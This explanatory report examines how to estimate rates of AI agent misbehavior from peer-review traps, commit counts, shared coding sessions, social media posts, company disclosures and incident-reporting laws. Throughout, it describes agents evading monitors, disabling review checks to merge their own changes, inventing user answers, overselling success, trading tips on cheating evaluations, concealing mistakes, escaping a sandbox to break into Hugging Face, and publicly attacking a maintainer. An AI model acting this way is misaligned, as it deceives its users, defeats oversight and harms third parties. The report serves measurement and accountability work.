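Recall is a much bigger problem. In trials before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, but a reviewer who rewrote the output or only asked the model questions would escape. The method was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues say that it may catch only the most careless use. Kim and colleagues provide two other measures of AI use under the same ban:

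| Method | Result under the ban |
|---|---|
| Planted test | 1.5% of reviews, by about 4.5% of reviewers |
| Anonymous survey after the review process | 22.5% of reviewers reported using a language model |
| Text classifier | About 48% of reviews classified as AI-generated or mixed |

None of these reliably estimates the total. Only about 7% of reviewers took the survey, and the organizers had excluded the reviewers they had caught. The classifier may also count reviews that people wrote and a model only polished, although the ban covered polishing too.

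Reviewers with permission to use language models provide a rough check on the planted test's recall. In that group, 91.5% of survey respondents said they had used one, but the test flagged only 2.9% of reviews. If the test was equally bad at catching use under the ban, use there was about 47% (1.5/2.9 × 91.5%), which is close to the classifier's figure and about twice the survey's. But reviewers who break a ban may paste in a model's text more often than those who use it for permitted tasks. The test would then catch a larger share of them, and 47% would be too high.

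A planted test can also disrupt the process it monitors. NeurIPS, another large conference, hid instructions in its 2026 papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer who saw a hidden instruction after converting a PDF to a Word document, assumed the authors had planted it, and initially rejected the paper.

Software projects could hide a similar instruction in their contribution guidelines. This would mostly catch people who submit an agent's text without reading it. Agents with such careless users probably misbehave more often than undisclosed agents in general, so an estimate of q0 from the flagged work would be too high.

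### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists. A biologist might tag 100 fish in a lake and later catch 50 fish, 10 of them tagged. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish, which gives a total of 500. In general, if the lists contain n1 and n2 units and m appear on both, the estimate is

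N = n1 × n2 / m

*Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) calls this the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. The estimator assumes that the population stays the same between catches and that the lists are independent. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, defines independence as a unit being equally likely to be on the first list whether or not it is on the second.

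The counts of Claude Code commits in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* can serve as two lists:

| How the October 2025 search found the commit | Commits |
|---|---|
| Bot account only | 6,183 |
| Bot account and message signature | 21,971 |
| Message signature only | 821,824 |
| Total | 849,978 |

The paper's own total is 850,157, which is 179 more than the parts add up to, but the difference is too small to affect the estimate. The account search found 28,154 commits and the message search 843,795, so

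N = 28,154 × 843,795 / 21,971 ≈ 1.08 million

This would mean that the two searches found 79% of Claude Code's commits and missed about 231,000. But that result is doubtful, partly because some of the message matches may be false. If a quarter of them were, as in the hand-checked sample covering several agents, the estimate would fall to 0.81 million.

The independence assumption is more doubtful still. Commits from Claude Code's own account might be more likely to have the standard message, because the user left all the defaults alone. They might also be less likely to have it, because naming the author as co-author is redundant. Let the odds of a message signature be θ times as high for commits from the agent's account as for its other commits. The number missed is then θ × 6,183 × 821,824 / 21,971:

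| θ | Missed commits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,000 | 0.87 million |
| 1 (independent lists) | 231,000 | 1.08 million |
| 10 | 2.3 million | 3.2 million |
| 100 | 23 million | 24 million |

Every row reproduces the observed counts exactly, so the data can't determine θ. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) makes the same point for any number of lists. Each estimate depends on an untestable assumption about how the lists relate to the units missing from all of them, and models that fit equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. The paper concludes that researchers who can't justify such an assumption should not publish an estimate.

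The assumption is clearly false for undisclosed work, because a developer who turns off attribution and commits from a personal account produces commits that can't appear on either list. If developers had made ten million such commits, both lists and their overlap would be the same, and the formula would still give 1.08 million. At best, that figure estimates how many commits had some chance of carrying a signature.

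Statisticians can relax the independence assumption by requiring it to hold only among units with the same recorded characteristics. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives the example of two lists that tend to cover different regions, which analysts can handle by adjusting for region. A similar adjustment would help here if the chance of a signature depended only on the project or the month, but it also depends on whether the user turned attribution off, which public records don't show.

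A random sample from the provider's logs would be a much better second list, because random selection makes it independent of the signatures. Suppose Anthropic drew 1,000 public Claude Code commits at random from its logs, and 400 of them were among the 850,157 the census found. The estimated total would be 850,157/0.4, or about 2.1 million, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.3 million. This estimate assumes that the census's matches are correct and that customers whose data Anthropic doesn't retain sign their commits as often as others do. Auditors could check the other 600 commits for signatures the census missed, and examine the unsigned ones for misbehavior.

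## What shared sessions, public posts and company reports can support

Few researchers can draw a random sample from a provider's logs, so most evidence on how agents misbehave in ordinary use comes from records that someone chose to release, such as developers' shared coding sessions, users' posts and companies' own reports. The AI involvement in these records is usually clear, but whether someone releases a record may depend on what the agent did.

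### Coding sessions that developers share

The study of 8,600 coding sessions found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs, and severe overselling of success in 1.8%. The researchers also examined the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these figures are rates, unlike a count of complaints.

Language models did most of the judging. The researchers developed the procedure in four steps:

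1. They gave Claude Fable a description of each behavior and some annotated sessions. It drafted detailed instructions for a judge, which they corrected by hand.
2. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, checked cases marked severe, compared the results with a small set they had labeled themselves, and revised the instructions.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol challenged each severe finding by making the best case that the agent had done nothing wrong. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.
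4. They chose Claude Opus 5 as the judge.

A case is severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one session, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool and received only empty replies. It invented the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions. In another, an agent switched off a project's review requirement, merged its own change, and switched the requirement back on. A case still counts if the damage is later undone.

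The procedure probably misses some severe cases. The researchers were mainly trying to avoid false accusations, so the judge treats a case as severe only if the log itself contains strong evidence. They also found lies by omission hard to catch, because the judge has to check the whole session for something the agent failed to do.

The denominator for monitor evasion is also too broad, because it includes many sessions that had no check to evade. If half of the sessions had a check, the rate among those would be 3.8%. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one developer's sessions, possibly because that developer had written detailed review rules that the agents could break. Without that developer, the rate across all remaining sessions would be about 1%, assuming the excluded sessions were a small part of the collection. Because so many cases came from one developer, a confidence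 interval that treated every session as independent would be too narrow.

Developers contribute to the collection by using a logging tool and making their logs public. The tool records a session before anyone knows how it will turn out, so the published logs may be less skewed by outcome than complaints are. But developers can withhold embarrassing sessions, and companies keep confidential work private. If those sessions go worse than average, the published rates are too low. Developers who keep public logs may also have stricter review rules than others, which would make the evasion rate too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 1.9% and 1.8% describe this collection rather than coding agents in general.

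The researchers warn against ranking models by these results. For example, one developer accounted for almost half of the evasion cases. If that person mostly used one model, that model would look far worse than its competitors. The researchers say a fair comparison would require giving each agent the same tasks.

### Posts about striking failures

People who post screenshots of an agent's lies can only report the lies they notice. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts from X for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organization in London. They looked for scheming (defined in their paper as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) and related behavior, such as ignoring a direct instruction. Their data cover both chatbots and agents from October 2025 to March 2026.

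| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts with an AI term, a term for scheming or shock, and an image or chat link | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a language model kept after a quick screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that a second model scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming-related behavior | 895 |
| Separate incidents after the removal of duplicates | 698 |

Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, but this figure depends on how the posts were screened, so it is not a misbehavior rate. The 183,420 are posts that looked as if they might report misbehavior, and the screening model was instructed to keep doubtful ones. A stricter screening that kept 50,000 posts, including all the genuine reports, would have raised the figure to 1.4%, and dividing by all the collected posts would lower it to 0.02%, without any difference in how AI systems behave.

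Calculating a rate would require the number of interactions in which an AI could have schemed, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues state that their method can't provide it. If the people who might post on X had 10 million such interactions, the 698 incidents would amount to about 70 per million, and if they had a billion, about 0.7 per million. Both figures would leave out every incident that nobody posted.

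For an incident to enter the count, a user has to notice it, consider it worth posting, be free to share it, and usually attach a screenshot or link. People are more likely to do all this when an agent wipes a production database than when it skips a test. Confidentiality keeps many professional developers from posting at all. For scheming in particular, the data can't show how often agents succeed in concealing their actions, because a user who doesn't notice the deception has nothing to post.

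Some of the posts may be exaggerated, faked or mistaken. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score for cases with partial evidence, minor behavior or doubts about credibility. Only 30 scored higher than 6. The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that test used only 52 posts, and the researchers used the same posts to choose the best of nine models, which tends to make the chosen model look better than it is.

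The total is probably still far below the real number of incidents, but the posts are good evidence that particular behaviors occur outside the laboratory. A single well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can behave a certain way in real use. In the highest-scoring incident, the maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, rejected an agent's pull request, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer. The maintainer documented the episode, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained nothing of the kind.

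### What a fivefold increase can mean

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, an increase of 4.9 times. Like the Vibe Security Radar's count of flaws, this count is a product in which only one factor, incidents per interaction, describes how the AI systems behave:

posted incidents = interactions × incidents per interaction × share of incidents posted with good evidence

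To allow for changes in posting, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the increase with the growth of two larger groups of posts:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts kept after screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 gives a factor of about 2.9. This corrects for anything that made people post more about AI misbehavior, such as a news story, if it affected credible and weak reports equally. It doesn't correct for a shift from chatbots to agents, which have more opportunities to do damage. It also doesn't correct for a rise in the share of posts with good evidence, which could happen if more people used command-line agents and posted screenshots of their output.

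Heavier use of agents could account for the rest of the increase. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the share of commits with a Claude Code signature grew by about 30% a month on average. If agent use among people on X grew at that rate, it would have risen 2.9-fold in the four months between the first and last periods. Combined with a 1.7-fold increase in posting, that would produce 4.9 times as many posted incidents even if agents misbehaved no more often per interaction. The exact match with the observed increase is a coincidence, and signed commits are only a rough guide to use. But unless someone measures how much use grew, the increase in posted incidents is not evidence that agents behaved worse.

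Statistical tests show that the rise in daily incidents is very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't identify the cause. Several popular agents came out during the period, including OpenClaw in November. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several possible explanations: more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies.

### What companies choose to publish

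AI companies can see much more than their users post, but they decide how much of it to publish. In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. According to Fortune (2026), the agents used it to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

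*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the voluntary disclosure framework and first six reports that OpenAI published on September 17. In one report, a model in training left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans. This happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent. Nobody can check that without knowing how many training episodes there were, since 27 in 10,000 would be a thousand times the rate of 27 in ten million. In another report, a model left notes about concealing mistakes "many" times.

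Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the Axios report. The total is not a count of misbehavior in ordinary use, because it combines incidents from real use with incidents from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also depends on what counts as one incident. The wiki episode could be one incident or 17,000. Similarly, the more than 16,000 requests that OpenAI's agents sent to a United Nations data site between April and June could be counted as one incident or many.

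Delays in disclosure can create false trends. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal before telling the government. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Counting incidents by disclosure date would show a surge in September 2026 even if agents had misbehaved at a constant rate since spring. If incidents were instead counted by the date they occurred, the most recent months would be undercounted because some of their incidents would not yet have been disclosed.

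Comparing companies by their disclosures is equally unreliable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from other developers did not mean they had none. Meta and Google have since had to explain incidents of their own.

Outsiders mainly discover the incidents that affect them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed in July that someone had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. If those agents had damaged only OpenAI's internal systems, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to discover the damage and disclose it.

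Companies may already have the data to calculate a proper misbehavior rate. OpenAI lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among the measures that protect its internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. A trajectory is the complete record of an agent's work on a task. OpenAI could therefore publish how many trajectories it monitored and how many it flagged. It could also estimate how much misbehavior the monitoring misses by auditing a random sample of the unflagged trajectories.

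OpenAI uses a different method for ordinary use, in which reasoning models look for signs of failure in how users respond (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). This can reveal kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to test for. A rate based on it alone would leave out failures that users never noticed, as would a rate based on Tang and colleagues' study of developer complaints.

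### A catalogue of 44 incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by the research nonprofit METR, catalogues 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. They come from three sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
| Public documents from Anthropic (21) and OpenAI (3) | 24 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

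METR picked the 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating it had found in its evaluations. It believes most of the 24 public incidents happened in real use. Anthropic accounts for 21 of these and OpenAI for three, but the difference reflects how much detail each company publishes. METR included every individual incident it found with a sufficient description, and all 21 appeared in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

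Of the 44 incidents, 25 (57%) involved both deception and going beyond the task. Neither METR nor the companies chose the cases at random, so this percentage may not hold for agent misbehavior in general. The catalogue is more useful for studying what agents do when they misbehave and which safeguards would stop them.

No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

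### Incidents missing from securities filings

Public companies also report to investors, and these reports offer a way to measure disclosure itself. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started from the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents mainly from news reports. They matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's filings for the following 12 months:

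| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A directly related legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the risk, or nothing | 300 | 97.7% |

The last row includes 278 incidents for which the filings discussed AI risks in general terms. An investor could read about those risks without learning that the incidents had happened.

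Most of the disclosed incidents had large financial effects or led to formal legal proceedings. They included losses of about $304 million at Zillow, a property website, and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. This is to be expected, because securities law requires companies to tell investors what is financially important, not everything that went wrong. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a company that didn't disclose an incident hasn't necessarily broken the law.

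The result is robust within its sample. Without the five companies with the most incidents, 53 incidents remain, of which 92.5% had no specific disclosure. Among the 42 most severe incidents, the share was 95.2%.

Multiplying the incidents in filings by 77 (307/4) to estimate a total would be a mistake, because all 307 were already public and failures that companies kept secret never entered the study. Of the original 1,389 incidents, Chincholikar and Chawla excluded 243 because they involved private companies, and 798 more because the record named no specific organization or they couldn't identify it with enough confidence. The remaining incidents involve many kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, so the 1.3% may not apply to the agents discussed here. Capture–recapture can't estimate the total either, because it requires a second, independent list, and the researchers searched filings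 only for incidents already in the database.

### Reporting laws and the Hugging Face incident

A legal duty to report means companies can't choose whether to disclose an incident, but only if the law covers it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, these two laws shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident.

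OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face tested that definition. During an internal evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

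This is because the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the attack did none of these. The law also covers some dangerous deception by a model, but not in safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. A spokesperson for the office defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

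The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Fischer and Presta note that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

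### How thresholds create missing data

Suppose agents break out of their restrictions 1,000 times in a year and injure someone in one case. A law that requires reports only of injuries would produce one report. If agents broke out 2,000 times the next year and injured nobody, it would produce none. Whether a breakout injures anyone depends partly on luck and on what the agent can reach, so a count of injuries is a poor measure of how agents behave.

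Reweighting can't account for incidents below the reporting threshold, because they have no chance of appearing in the record. Lowering the threshold would make reports rise sharply in the first year, even if agents' behavior didn't change.

An absence of reports could mean that there were no serious incidents, or that developers failed to discover or report them. At the August hearing, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." When a company does file a report, it goes to the state rather than to the public.

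Rules based on model size leave out still more. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticize New York's law for defining its scope by the money and computing power used in training. The risk from an agent also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where people use it. Developers who release a model for anyone to download often can't observe what it does afterward, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to others in the supply chain.

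### Proposals for broader duties

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Both changes would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. It defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not.

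Two of GovAI's other recommendations would make the records more complete. More reliable attribution would help identify the responsible agent, and data retention rules would preserve the logs. The logs could also provide a denominator for misbehavior rates if developers had to count all agent sessions as well as the ones that went wrong.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate an 18-day period, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity well before that period. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

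The remaining recommendations are to require plans for fixing failures, share the lessons across the industry, and test "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. The lawsuit strengthens the case for a safe harbor because other companies may conclude that admitting an incident is expensive, even when they aren't legally required to report it. But too much protection could shield companies from responsibility for harm they should have prevented.

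One argument against broader duties is that the technology changes quickly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and that waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. It supports gathering more evidence and giving the government enough information on serious incidents, so its caution does not justify keeping today's threshold forever.

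A more practical objection is the volume of reports. If developers had to report 20,000 episodes a year and each report took an hour to read, reading them all would take about ten officials working full time. Officials could also miss serious incidents among the trivial ones. Developers could avoid this by submitting totals for minor episodes and full accounts only for serious ones. But the totals would be comparable only if all developers counted episodes the same way, and Matias and Zhang warn that transparency efforts will be unreliable until incident reporting has standards.

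Broader reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents less will have less to report. Requiring a minimum level of monitoring would reduce this incentive. Not all companies oppose stricter rules, however. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

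### The sources compared

| Records | Who decides what others see | Denominator | Probable effect of selection | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat coding sessions | Developers who log and publish their work | Sessions examined | Direction unknown | Severe evasion in 1.9% of these sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% |
| Posts on X (Shaffer Shane and colleagues) | Users who notice a failure and post it | None for AI use | Favors striking failures and misses successful concealment | The behaviors occur in real use, and credible posts rose faster than general complaints |
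| Company disclosures and log reviews | Mainly the companies, sometimes outsiders their agents affect | Rarely public | Leaves out undetected and unpublished episodes | Particular failures happened, and companies know of many more than they have published |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | The companies and METR | None | Favors interesting, well-described cases that someone caught | Agents have knowingly overstepped their instructions, sometimes deceptively |
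| Securities filings (Chincholikar and Chawla) | Listed companies, guided by financial importance | 307 incidents already public | Favors costly incidents and legal cases | Filings rarely identify publicly known AI incidents |
| Mandatory incident reports | Lawmakers who set the threshold, and developers who apply it | None | Leaves out most near misses and test incidents | A lack of reports is weak evidence that agents behave well |
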